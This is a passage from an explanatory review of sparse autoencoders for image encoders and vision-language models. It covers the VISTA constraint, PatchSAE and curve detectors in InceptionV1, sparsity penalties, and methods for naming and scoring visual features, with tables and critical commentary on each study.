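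The first term is the usual loss for predicting captions and answers. In the second, **x**ₗ is an image token at layer *l*, SAEₗ(**x**ₗ) is its reconstruction by that layer's text dictionary, and *M* is the set of layers where the constraint applies. The dictionaries stay fixed, so the projector can reduce this term only by producing image tokens that the dictionaries reconstruct well. Kravets and colleagues applied the constraint to the first five layers. Applying it to every layer gave fewer matches near the end of the model.

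They scored matches much as Venhoff and colleagues had. At each layer, they looked up the descriptions of the three strongest features on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features, and asked a language model whether at least one described something visible. For Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta trained without captions, the constraint roughly tripled the average matching rate. The rate with the constraint was 0.63 on ordinary test images and 0.58 on images such as sketches, paintings and clip art, although the training data were mostly photographs.

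The constraint also brought reconstruction error and the number of active features close to their values for text from the first layer. The result for reconstruction error is unsurprising because training minimised it directly. The matching rate is better evidence because training never used the descriptions.

Without the constraint, image tokens in the Gemma models came to resemble text only in late layers, as in the earlier study. In Llama-3.1-8B the matching rate stayed low in every layer, so late alignment is not a general rule. VISTA shows that a projector can learn to use a language model's features, but it does not show that ordinary models already use them.

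A feature may correctly describe the picture but activate on the wrong patch. Kravets and colleagues tested this on 380 photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. For features that named a specific object, they checked whether the token with the strongest activation lay inside that object's box. The table gives the share that did, along with results on two benchmarks. GQA tests how well a model answers questions about objects and their relations, and POPE tests whether it reports objects that aren't there.

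| Encoder and language model | Correct location | GQA accuracy, without and with the constraint | POPE F1, without and with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 43.0, 41.0 | 80.2, 75.1 |
| DINOv2, Gemma-2-2B | 0.93 | 43.5, 42.1 | 72.5, 74.9 |
| CLIP, Gemma-2-9B | 0.64 | 49.6, 44.2 | 82.5, 77.0 |
| DINOv2, Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 47.4, 47.3 | 83.0, 82.0 |
| CLIP, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 41.3, 44.5 | 76.5, 79.6 |
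| DINOv2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 41.0, 51.6 | 78.5, 83.3 |

DINOv2 kept features in the right place with all three language models. CLIP's lowest score may be little better than chance, since a random token would fall inside a box covering a fifth of the picture 20% of the time. Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because matching whole pictures to captions, as CLIP is trained to do, does little to preserve local detail, while DINOv2's training encourages it. A third encoder, I-JEPA, which learns by predicting missing parts of images, scored between 0.70 and 0.77.

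The constraint's effect on performance depends on the combination of language model and image encoder. With CLIP, it lowered both scores for the Gemma models, including a drop of about five points in each score for the larger one. With Llama, it improved both scores for both encoders. Kravets and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to satisfy the constraint without losing something else, and that in Llama it acts as a useful restriction on the projector.

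### Editing part of a picture with text features

If image tokens use text features, changing one of those features on a few patches should change the model's output about those patches. Kravets and colleagues tried to remove or replace one object in each of 100 photographs. To remove a cat, they subtracted a cat feature's direction from the tokens covering it, in the first three layers of Gemma-2-2B. To replace it with a dog, they added a dog feature's direction.

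A language model scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it succeeded but introduced invented details, and 2 if it succeeded without them. The comparison included earlier methods that edit CLIP's activations using dictionaries trained on CLIP itself.

| Method | Encoder | Mean score, removal | Mean score, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text features, with the constraint | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
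| Text features, without the constraint | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text features, with the constraint | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Text features, without the constraint | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Best earlier method for each task | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.99 |

The large improvement with DINOv2 is strong evidence that the constraint lets text features control image tokens. The failure without the constraint agrees with Rajaram and colleagues' finding that directions calculated from words don't steer image tokens in an ordinary model.

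Kravets and colleagues report gains of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement over the best earlier methods, but those comparisons also change the encoder from CLIP to DINOv2. When all the methods use CLIP, the earlier ones do much better. The constraint lowered the steering scores for CLIP, perhaps because its features are so often active on the wrong patches.

With DINOv2, removal also led to invented details in the new descriptions of 49 of the 100 photographs, and it fully succeeded in another 47. After the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for example, the language model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf sitting there. Subtracting a direction doesn't supply the background behind the cat, so the language model invents something plausible. Replacing the cat with a dog left the couch and pillow in the description.

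As a check, they used the same picture but applied the change from cat to dog to the text tokens instead. The model then described a dog playing in the grass next to a cat. This suggests that the successful edit changed how the model represented the picture, rather than just making it likely to mention dogs, but the check used only one picture.

### Adapting the dictionary to a multimodal model

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, instead adapted existing text dictionaries by training them further on activations from three models that accept images. In early layers, training on image tokens rotated the feature directions much more than training on text tokens did. The researchers therefore used only text tokens, which pick up information about the image as they pass through the model.

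Comparing each feature's direction before and after this training shows which features changed. Batra and colleagues counted a feature as adapted if it was active on questions about pictures and its direction was among the quarter that had turned the most. By this definition, about 5% of features in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5 had adapted. These figures are a limited measure of change, because a quarter of the features would meet the direction criterion even if all of them had barely moved.

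The adapted features affected answers about pictures. Batra and colleagues selected features related to spatial relations, such as "left of" or "behind", and removed their directions from the text tokens in every layer. Removing one of the top features lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, and changed general accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Removing random features in PaliGemma 2 lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points. The spatial questions came from the examples that activated each feature most strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on a random set.

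Selecting features only because they were more active on spatial questions worked much less well. Removing those features from PaliGemma 2 lowered spatial accuracy by 15 points but general accuracy by 26, so they were important for far more than spatial relations.

Batra and colleagues also trained a dictionary from scratch on LLaVA-MORE. Its ten top-ranked spatial features were active on every test example, and removing them had almost no effect. This doesn't prove that starting from a text dictionary produces better features, because the new dictionary had no earlier version to compare it with and the researchers had to select its features by activity alone.

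## Training a sparse autoencoder on an image model

An image encoder produces activation vectors just as a language model does, so researchers can train a dictionary on those vectors instead of using one learned from text. The autoencoder and its loss stay the same. The new decisions are which pictures, which layer, and which positions in each picture to take the vectors from.

### How an image model processes a picture

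Most current image encoders, including CLIP's and DINOv2, are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that an ordinary transformer can classify images very well if it receives them as a sequence of patches. The model converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. Each patch then has its own residual stream, like a token of text. An extra position, the CLS token, starts with the same vector for every image and gathers information from the patches layer by layer. CLIP computes its summary of the image from the final CLS vector.

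In most language models a token receives information only from earlier tokens, but in a vision transformer every patch can receive information from every other. A feature that activates on a patch therefore doesn't necessarily describe what is in that patch.

A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 instead slides small filters across the picture. Each filter computes one number at each position, so a layer's output is a grid of activation vectors with one number per filter. The vector at each grid position serves the same purpose as a patch vector.

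### Decomposing image representations before 2024

Two older techniques, feature visualisation and network dissection, study image models one neuron at a time. Feature visualisation revealed the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Network dissection compares the areas of pictures where a neuron is active with areas that people have labelled, such as doors or grass. Results from both techniques are hard to interpret when a neuron responds to several different things.

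Other researchers had looked for directions instead, at first by collecting pictures of a chosen concept and training a classifier to separate them from random pictures. Later methods needed no labelled concepts. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) cut random crops from all the pictures that a network assigned to one class and collected the network's activation vectors for the crops. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few shared directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or the weights.

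For the class "chain saw", this gave directions for the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. It also helped to explain why a network had mislabelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential directions were for dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people using shovels.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that three concept-extraction methods all solve the dictionary-learning problem under different constraints. Clustering allows only one direction per vector, PCA requires directions at right angles, and matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers. The paper listed a sparse autoencoder as a fourth option, months before the 2023 studies of language models. On ResNet50, a convolutional network, PCA had the lowest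 relative reconstruction error (0.54, compared with 0.57 for matrix factorisation and 0.66 for clustering), but its directions changed the most when the researchers repeated the extraction on different subsets of the pictures. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the same view to models whose designers choose the concepts in advance.

Work on language models contributed the use of a single large autoencoder, but not the idea of decomposing image representations. The autoencoder is trained on activations from all kinds of pictures at once and has far more features than the activation vectors have dimensions. CRAFT instead learns a separate small dictionary for each class. Together, these dictionaries can also contain more directions than dimensions, but because they are learned separately, nothing ensures that "grass" is the same direction in two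 of them.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained L1 autoencoders on five early layers of the network. These layers make a good test because researchers had already catalogued their neurons, including a family that responds to curves at particular angles. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many features as its layer had neurons.

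Gorton took vectors from ten positions in each picture in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations. Training used 5 billion vectors, counting repeats, so each one was used several hundred times, whereas Bricken and colleagues had used no vector twice.

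To test the features, Gorton drew artificial curves at many angles and sizes. Some features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to angles that no neuron covered. The dictionary also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions. The neuron's main components were one feature for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher L1 penalty. The double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, so the double-curve feature depended on the training settings.

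Parts of InceptionV1 divide into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save compute, Gorton trained on only one branch in two of the layers, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. Dictionaries trained later on all branches of one layer showed that this shortcut was risky, because many features were spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated on the chosen branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and found examples of features spread across layers too.

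Gorton called the paper a very early report and presented examples without measuring how typical they were. The examples still show that a dictionary can find features in an image model that researchers had missed in years of careful work on its neurons.

### CLS vectors or patches

Hugo Fry trained one of the first sparse autoencoders for a vision transformer in 2024, using ImageNet pictures and the CLS vectors from a late layer of CLIP. The CLS vector summarises the picture, so its features tend to describe the whole scene. Fry's examples include features for the 1950s, for Italy and for animals eating other animals. Each picture has only one CLS vector, so training takes little compute. But a CLS feature doesn't show where in the picture something is. If a picture contains a dog and a bicycle, the features for both activate on the same vector.

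Training on patches shows where in a picture each feature activates, and supplies hundreds of vectors per picture. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder for CLIP, on all the patches and the CLS token together. In two pictures of hens in different styles, the same feature activated on the hen, while features for yellow and for a net each activated in only one picture.

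The eight dictionaries described in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* were also trained on vectors from every position. Each belongs to a different layer of a public version of CLIP, has 65,536 features, and was trained on 1.2 billion vectors from 4.5 million pictures.

### Which layer and which pictures

Late layers are the usual choice because their features tend to describe objects and scenes. Lim and colleagues compared four of the 12 layers in their version of CLIP on a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11, the strongest features on a patch showing the bridge responded to the bridge itself, while at layers 8 and 5 they responded to its triangular shape. At layer 2, the features were harder to interpret. But the last layers may not be the best. In the suite of eight dictionaries, the features at layer 20 scored as the clearest on an automated test, ahead of those at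 layer 22, which earlier work had used more often. The suite's creators describe this analysis as preliminary.

ImageNet is convenient because its labels help researchers interpret features, but it is much narrower than the internet pictures that CLIP learned from. The suite used LAION, a large collection of web pictures that is closer to CLIP's training data. A dictionary trained on ImageNet can still work on other datasets. Lim and colleagues found that a feature for Christmas also activated on Christmas objects in datasets of food and pets. A feature for hockey and skating activated only weakly on datasets of flowers and pets, which had little related content.

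Replacing a language model's activations with reconstructions makes its predictions worse, but doing the same to CLIP often improves its training loss, which measures how well it matches pictures to captions. Lim and colleagues report that the loss fell from 1.90 to 1.78 with Fry's dictionary and from 1.96 to 1.89 with PatchSAE. The narrowness of ImageNet may explain this. A dictionary trained on ImageNet probably discards variation that CLIP needs for other pictures but that only adds noise on ImageNet. The dictionary can still lose useful information when the loss improves, since PatchSAE's reconstructions reduced CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures from 68.3% to 64.8%.

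### How many features

PatchSAE has 49,152 features for vectors of 768 numbers, an expansion factor of 64. Lim and colleagues tested different expansion factors on CLS vectors from a larger version of CLIP. Increasing the factor from 32 to 128 lowered the squared error only from 0.0028 to 0.0025, so most of the extra features contributed little.

Many features in these dictionaries are also of little use. Nearly all of Fry's belonged to a cluster that activated rarely and without an obvious pattern, similar to the one Bricken and colleagues found in text. A dictionary a quarter of the size gave similar results. PatchSAE has such a cluster too, and many of its features are impossible to interpret. Fry's explanation was that ImageNet has too little variety to fill so large a dictionary. If so, the number and range of pictures matter more than the number of features.

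### Patches use more features than text

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured L0, the number of active features, across the layers of a CLIP encoder. Each patch had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 per token in public dictionaries for GPT-2. Patches near the centre of the picture had more active features than those at the edge, and this remained true up to the last layer. The CLS token had few in early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7, presumably because by then it has gathered information from the patches.

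The suite of eight dictionaries also shows this difference between centre and edge. Its autoencoders use TopK with 32 active features for every patch, so a complicated patch cannot have more. Instead, the central patches had larger reconstruction errors throughout training. This may be due more to the photographs than to CLIP, since photographers usually put the subject in the middle.

L0 depends heavily on the L1 penalty, which weakens the comparison with GPT-2. In one of Joseph and colleagues' tests, on the output of CLIP's first MLP layer, reducing the penalty's coefficient λ tenfold raised L0 from 57 to 598 and the variance explained from 89% to 99%. A fair comparison would need dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. TopK autoencoders with 64 active features explained 68% to 83% of the variance in the residual stream, so patches don't strictly require hundreds of features.

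The difference between patches and the CLS token is more reliable, because both can go through the same autoencoder. In the test with an L0 of 57, the CLS token had an average of only 3.4 active features. Lim and colleagues also found a large difference when they trained separate dictionaries with the same λ:

| Layer of CLIP (of 12) | Vectors used for training | Active features per vector |
|---|---|---|
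| 11 | CLS only | 25 |
| 11 | All positions | 149 |
| 8 | All positions | 182 |
| 5 | All positions | 299 |
| 2 | All positions | 243 |

### Which sparsity rule

Fry, Gorton, and Lim and colleagues used the L1 penalty. Later work mostly moved to TopK and related methods, as work on text did. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the Matryoshka method to CLIP and explained more than 90% of the variance at a sparsity of about 80%. About a fifth of the features were therefore active at once, whereas in dictionaries for language models the share is usually well below 1%.

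TopK has no L1 penalty, but Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, found that adding a penalty before the selection makes visual features clearer. Under plain TopK, a feature that just misses the cut has no effect on the reconstruction, so training doesn't push its strength towards zero. It can come close to being selected on many unrelated pictures. They tested two penalties separately:

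$$R_1 = \lVert \mathbf{a}-\mathbf{z}\rVert_1, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{a}\rVert_1}{\lVert \mathbf{a}\rVert_2}$$

Here **a** is the list of feature strengths before TopK, and **z** is the list after it. The first penalty is the sum of the strengths that TopK discards. The second is the sum of all the strengths divided by the L2 norm of the list. The square of this ratio is roughly the number of features that contribute substantially.

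Suppose the strengths are 5, 4, 3 and 1 and TopK keeps two. The first penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, and training can reduce it without shrinking the two features TopK keeps. The second penalty is 13/√51, or 1.82, and its square is about 3.3. If the strengths were 9, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, their sum would be the same, but the square of the second penalty would be about 1.9. Doubling every strength leaves the second penalty unchanged, so it doesn't cause the shrinkage that the L1 penalty does.

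Both penalties apply only to features that TopK selects at least once in the training batch. Otherwise, features that TopK never selects would be penalized with nothing to counteract the penalty, and would die. In one setting with CLIP, removing this restriction raised the number of dead features from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues trained on one vector per picture from CLIP, from SigLIP2 (a similar encoder from Google) and from a vision transformer trained to classify labelled pictures. Their main measure is the average similarity of the pictures that activate a feature, giving more weight to strong activations. These are the results on ImageNet with 32 active features:

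| Encoder | Similarity score: plain TopK, first penalty, second penalty | Variance explained, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498, 0.526, 0.503 | 77.5%, 77.4%, 77.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586, 0.594, 0.586 | 77.4%, 77.4%, 77.5% |
| Classifier | 0.346, 0.474, 0.414 | 77.6%, 78.0%, 80.0% |

The gain is large for the classifier and small for the other two. The researchers chose λ to maximise this score on separate pictures, and they measured similarity with the same encoder that the dictionary decomposes, so the score could favour their method. However, a check based on ImageNet's labels gave mostly similar results. For CLIP, an average of 22% of the pictures that activated a feature came from that feature's most common class, and this rose to 28% with the first penalty.

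TopK autoencoders reconstruct worse when *k* changes after training. The second penalty reduces this problem by concentrating the strengths in fewer features. A classifier that received only the few strongest features also did better with this penalty, but with enough features all three versions reached about 82% accuracy. These dictionaries all use one vector per picture, so it is unclear whether the penalties would help as much on patches.

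### What PatchSAE found about adapting CLIP

Lim and colleagues built PatchSAE to find out what changes inside CLIP when someone adapts it to a new task. They started with the residual stream at layer 11, an L1 penalty and pictures from ImageNet. Then they converted activations on patches into a description of a whole class:

1. For each picture, count the patches on which a feature's strength exceeds 0.2.
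2. Add up these counts over all the pictures in a class.
3. Rank the features by their totals, which gives the features most typical of that class.

The researchers tested whether CLIP uses these features by having it classify pictures without further training. CLIP compares the vector for a picture with the vectors for sentences that name each class and picks the closest. When they replaced the activations at layer 11 with the autoencoder's reconstructions, leaving out the features most typical of each class, accuracy fell sharply. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen features had little effect until the number became large. With every feature removed, accuracy was 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

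They also tried keeping only the features typical of a class, and accuracy rose as they kept more. This is weaker evidence, since choosing the features by the picture's true class gives CLIP information about the correct answer.

The adaptation method they studied, MaPLe, leaves CLIP's weights alone and adds a few learned tokens to the inputs and early layers of both its image and text encoders. Training these tokens on a handful of labelled pictures per class can greatly improve accuracy. One possibility is that the adapted model detects properties that CLIP didn't detect before. Another is that it detects the same properties but connects them to the right classes. Because the weights stay the same, Lim and colleagues could apply one dictionary to both versions and compare the most typical features of each class on 11 collections of pictures. The table shows five of them:

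| Pictures | Typical features per class: both versions, CLIP only, adapted only | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.8, 0.0, 0.0 | 56%, 88% |
| Everyday objects | 11.3, 0.0, 0.0 | 93%, 97% |
| Aircraft | 10.1, 0.3, 0.0 | 22%, 31% |
| Textures | 8.9, 0.3, 1.7 | 53%, 75% |
| Satellite images | 6.9, 0.5, 4.1 | 43%, 73% |

Accuracy on flower images rose by 32 percentage points while the typical features hardly changed. When both versions of the model had to classify using the same few features, the adapted one did better. Lim and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement comes from new connections between existing features and classes. The main exception is satellite images, where features related to the classes became active and irrelevant ones became inactive, so the adapted model may also have learned to detect something new.

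The new connections may lie partly in the text encoder, which MaPLe also changes. Moving the vector for a flower's name closer to the right pictures would improve accuracy without changing any image feature. The new connections also seem specific to the classes used for adaptation. On other classes from the same collections, accuracy fell from 69% to 68% for flowers and from 62% to 56% for satellite images.

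The method could also understate how much the features change. The dictionary was trained on the original CLIP, so it may have no feature for a property that only the adapted model represents. As a check, the researchers trained another dictionary on a version of CLIP adapted to ImageNet, and removing or keeping features had similar effects with both dictionaries. But this doesn't rule out new features in the models adapted to the other collections.

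### How many vectors a set of pictures gives

PatchSAE's version of CLIP takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each picture has 224/16 = 14 patches along each side, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch vectors, or 197 vectors with the CLS vector. One pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures therefore gives 1.2 million × 197, or about 236 million vectors, compared with 1.2 million from the CLS token alone.

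If 26 of 65,536 features are active on each CLS vector, as in Fry's dictionary, the average feature activates about 480 times in one pass. If 149 of 49,152 are active at each position, as in PatchSAE, it activates about 700,000 times. But the 236 million vectors come from only 1.2 million pictures, and patches from the same picture have much in common. Bricken and colleagues' vectors came from 40 million passages of text, about 33 times the number of pictures.

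## Naming visual features and scoring how clear they are

Researchers interpret a visual feature as they do a text feature, by starting with the inputs that activate it most strongly, but turning those inputs into a description that others can test is harder for images. A program can find and count characters and words in text, which is how Bricken and colleagues checked their Arabic-script feature. No simple program recognises "striped" or "asleep" in a photograph, so checking a visual feature requires people, labels or another neural network, all of which are sometimes wrong.

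Photographs also differ from one another in many ways at once. If the pictures that activate a feature most strongly all show green parrots on branches, the feature could be responding to parrots, feathers, the colour green, leaves or a blurred background. A researcher can replace a single word in a sentence, but changing only a parrot's colour in a photograph takes careful image editing.

### Strongest pictures and heat maps

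To name a feature, researchers usually start by running the image model on a large collection of pictures and displaying the dozen or so that activate the feature most. If the autoencoder works on patches, they can also shade each patch by the feature's strength there. The resulting heat map can show whether the feature responds to a parrot or to the leaves around it. It can't distinguish the parrot from its colour, because both occupy the same patches. It can also highlight the wrong patches, because patches exchange information inside the model.

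Two cases in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) show that a plausible label can be far from what a feature responds to. One feature seemed to fit the label "sports ball", but the four pictures that activated it most strongly were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. A group of features for birds with orange upperparts activated on orange birds, but in three of the four pictures with the strongest activation, the orange was on the underparts. These features came from CLS vectors, so there were no heat maps to show which part of each picture mattered.

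### Names from CLIP's text encoder

Because CLIP gives pictures and captions comparable vectors, researchers can name one of its features without looking at any pictures, by comparing the feature's direction with the vectors for words. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 features on the final image vectors of a CLIP model. They then computed CLIP's text vector for each of the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave every feature the closest one:

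$$\text{name}_i \;=\; \arg\max_{v\in V}\; \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\, T(v)\big)$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, *V* is the list of words and T(*v*) is the text vector for the word *v*. The direction is what the decoder outputs when only this feature is active, so the name is the word closest to a picture containing only this feature. The names included "turquoise", "striped", "sunglasses", "fog" and "smiling". The feature named "asleep" activated on sleeping animals of several species, in image collections that the autoencoder was not trained on. Rao and colleagues picked these examples from features whose directions were especially close to their names.

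The list of words limits how precise a name can be. Two features received the same name, the word for bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got the right name. When they removed the word for bridges instead, the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a famous bridge of the matching kind. A clear feature can therefore get a wrong name because the right one is missing from the list.

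To test the names, Rao and colleagues showed 22 people the pictures that most strongly activated 15 features and 9 of CLIP's neurons. Participants rated how consistent each set of 12 pictures was and how well the assigned word described it. Features scored higher than neurons on both questions. Features whose directions were far from any word also had less consistent pictures, so a low cosine similarity is a rough sign of a bad name. The sample is small, and the neurons were named with a different method, so the difference in name ratings could partly reflect the naming method.

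A second test used photographs that people had labelled for 102 scene attributes. For each photograph, the researchers compared the attributes predicted by the named features with the true labels, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes in both sets divided by the number in either. The named features scored 18.3%, lower than the 22.0% from comparing CLIP's image vector directly with the attribute words, without an autoencoder.

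The method works only where images and text share an embedding space, as they do at CLIP's output. It can't name features in DINOv2, which has no text encoder. Even in CLIP, the image and text directions for the same concept can be far apart. The name also depends only on the decoder's direction, while the encoder determines when the feature activates. Each name therefore still needs to be checked against the images that activate the feature most strongly.

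### The monosemanticity score

A feature can respond to one clear thing that no word on a list describes. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a score that needs no names, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, with more weight on pairs in which both pictures activate the feature strongly:

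$$\mathrm{MS}_k \;=\; \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

The similarity s<sub>nm</sub> is the cosine similarity between the vectors a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, produces for images *n* and *m*. The strength ã<sub>n</sub> is the activation of feature *k* on image *n*, rescaled so that its values across the collection range from 0 to 1. The paper prints the formula with the number of pairs in the denominator instead of the total weight. That version would score any feature that is active on few images near zero, so it doesn't fit the reported scores, which go up to 1.00.

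Suppose a feature activates on only three pictures in a large collection: two of parrots, with strengths 1 and 0.8, and one of a ruler, with strength 0.2.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parrot, second parrot | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| First parrot, ruler | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Second parrot, ruler | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.756 |

The score is 0.756/1.16, or 0.65. If the ruler activated the feature at full strength, the weights would be 0.8, 1 and 0.8, and the score would fall to 0.35.

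Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement on 1,000 pairs of units drawn from CLIP's neurons and three dictionaries. For each pair, three online workers saw the 16 pictures that most strongly activated each unit and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and at least 93% when they differed by more than 0.8.

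The study deliberately included many pairs with large differences in score. In a typical dictionary, the scores have a mean and a standard deviation of about 0.2, so two random features often differ by less than 0.3. For pairs that close, agreement was only 56% to 71%. The score is good at separating very clear features from very unclear ones but unreliable for ranking features with similar scores. The workers also saw only the pictures that activated each feature most strongly, whereas the score covers weak activations too.

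Features in CLIP's last layer had average scores of 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the dictionary, compared with 0.01 for neurons. Even in a dictionary with no more features than neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than neurons. But sparsity alone accounts for much of this gap. A neuron has some activation on nearly every picture, so its score is close to the average similarity of two random pictures, whatever the pictures that activate it most strongly look like. This would explain why the neurons' scores hardly differ.

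The score also depends on which encoder measures similarity. A smaller version of CLIP gives any two photographs a fairly high similarity. Using that encoder, the neurons scored 0.48 and the features averaged 0.54 to 0.62. Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable.

Narrow features also score higher than broad ones, which is a more basic problem. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals, with five nested groups of features. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group, whose three features have to cover everything, to 0.24 in the last. A feature for birds in general responds to more varied pictures than a feature for one species, so it gets a lower score even if all of those pictures show birds. The "asleep" feature would probably score lower for the same reason.

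Klotz and colleagues found that the average score hardly changed when they replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations. This may be because the inputs that most strongly activate a direction can resemble one another even when the direction is random, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. The score was designed for single features, so this result matters most when researchers use the average to judge a whole dictionary.

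### Predicting activations from captions

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the autointerpretability score from text to images by turning each picture into 16 short captions:

1. Train an autoencoder on patch vectors. Divide each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and average the feature's strength over the patches in each cell.
2. Have LLaVA 1.5 describe the textures, shapes and colours in each cell.
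3. Find the ten pictures with the highest average activation. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, with activations rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give the model this explanation and the captions for the other five pictures and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 cells.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

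One feature from a dictionary for bird photographs was explained as responding to green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass, and scored 0.76. As a check, the researchers shuffled the captions for each feature in one dictionary, and the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero. The predictions therefore depend on how the captions describe each cell.

They also asked people to do the language model's job for two features, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five pictures labelled with the activations, reduced to low, medium or high. They described the feature and then predicted the activations in ten new pictures. After the researchers removed unusable answers, 16 participants remained. The language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores across 14 of the 20 new pictures. The other six had no activation anywhere,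 so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for them.

With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The result shows that pictures that were hard for people tended to be hard for the language model too. It doesn't show that people find high-scoring features clearer than low-scoring ones. Testing that would require many features of varying quality, and this study had only two, both fairly clear. The language model predicted both features better than people did, scoring 0.66 and 0.88, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

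A clear feature can still score low if the captions omit what it responds to, the grid cuts an object into unrecognisable pieces, or the language model misses the pattern. Chiaburu and colleagues note that newer models could process the pictures directly, without captions.

### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of autoencoder on three image encoders and three collections of pictures, and compared seven common measures across the 27 resulting dictionaries. The measures included the two clarity scores, reconstruction quality, the share of active features and the similarity between feature directions. Only three pairs of measures correlated strongly, and none of those pairs included a clarity score. The two clarity scores didn't correlate with each other either. The researchers concluded that no single measure is enough to show that visual features are interpretable.

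The table averages their results over the nine dictionaries of each type. The plain autoencoders use an L1 penalty, and the matching-pursuit ones select features one at a time, up to 100 per patch.

| Autoencoder | Share of features active | Autointerpretability score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

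Some of the disagreement probably comes from the formula for the monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues used it as Pach and colleagues had printed it, dividing by the number of pairs. This gives a low score to a feature that is active on few pictures, even if those pictures are nearly identical. The averages in the table fall with the share of active features, as we would expect from this formula. Dividing by the total weight instead might give better agreement.

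The plain and TopK dictionaries were also hardly sparse. Of the 12,288 features in each, a patch activates about 6,100 in a plain dictionary and 2,460 in a TopK one, which is more than the 384 or 768 numbers in the activation vectors themselves. Only the matching-pursuit dictionaries are about as sparse as those for language models, and they had the highest average autointerpretability score. The study is therefore good evidence that reconstruction quality doesn't guarantee clear features, but weak evidence about how well the measures agree on sparse dictionaries.

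### Matching features to human labels

If people have already labelled a collection of pictures, researchers can check features against the labels directly. Klotz and colleagues used bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as a striped belly or a cone-shaped bill, and photographs of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They treated a feature as present in a picture whenever its strength was above zero, and measured its agreement with a label by the F1 score:

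$$F_1 \;=\; \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, *P*, is the share of the feature's pictures that have the label. Recall, *R*, is the share of the labelled pictures on which the feature is active.

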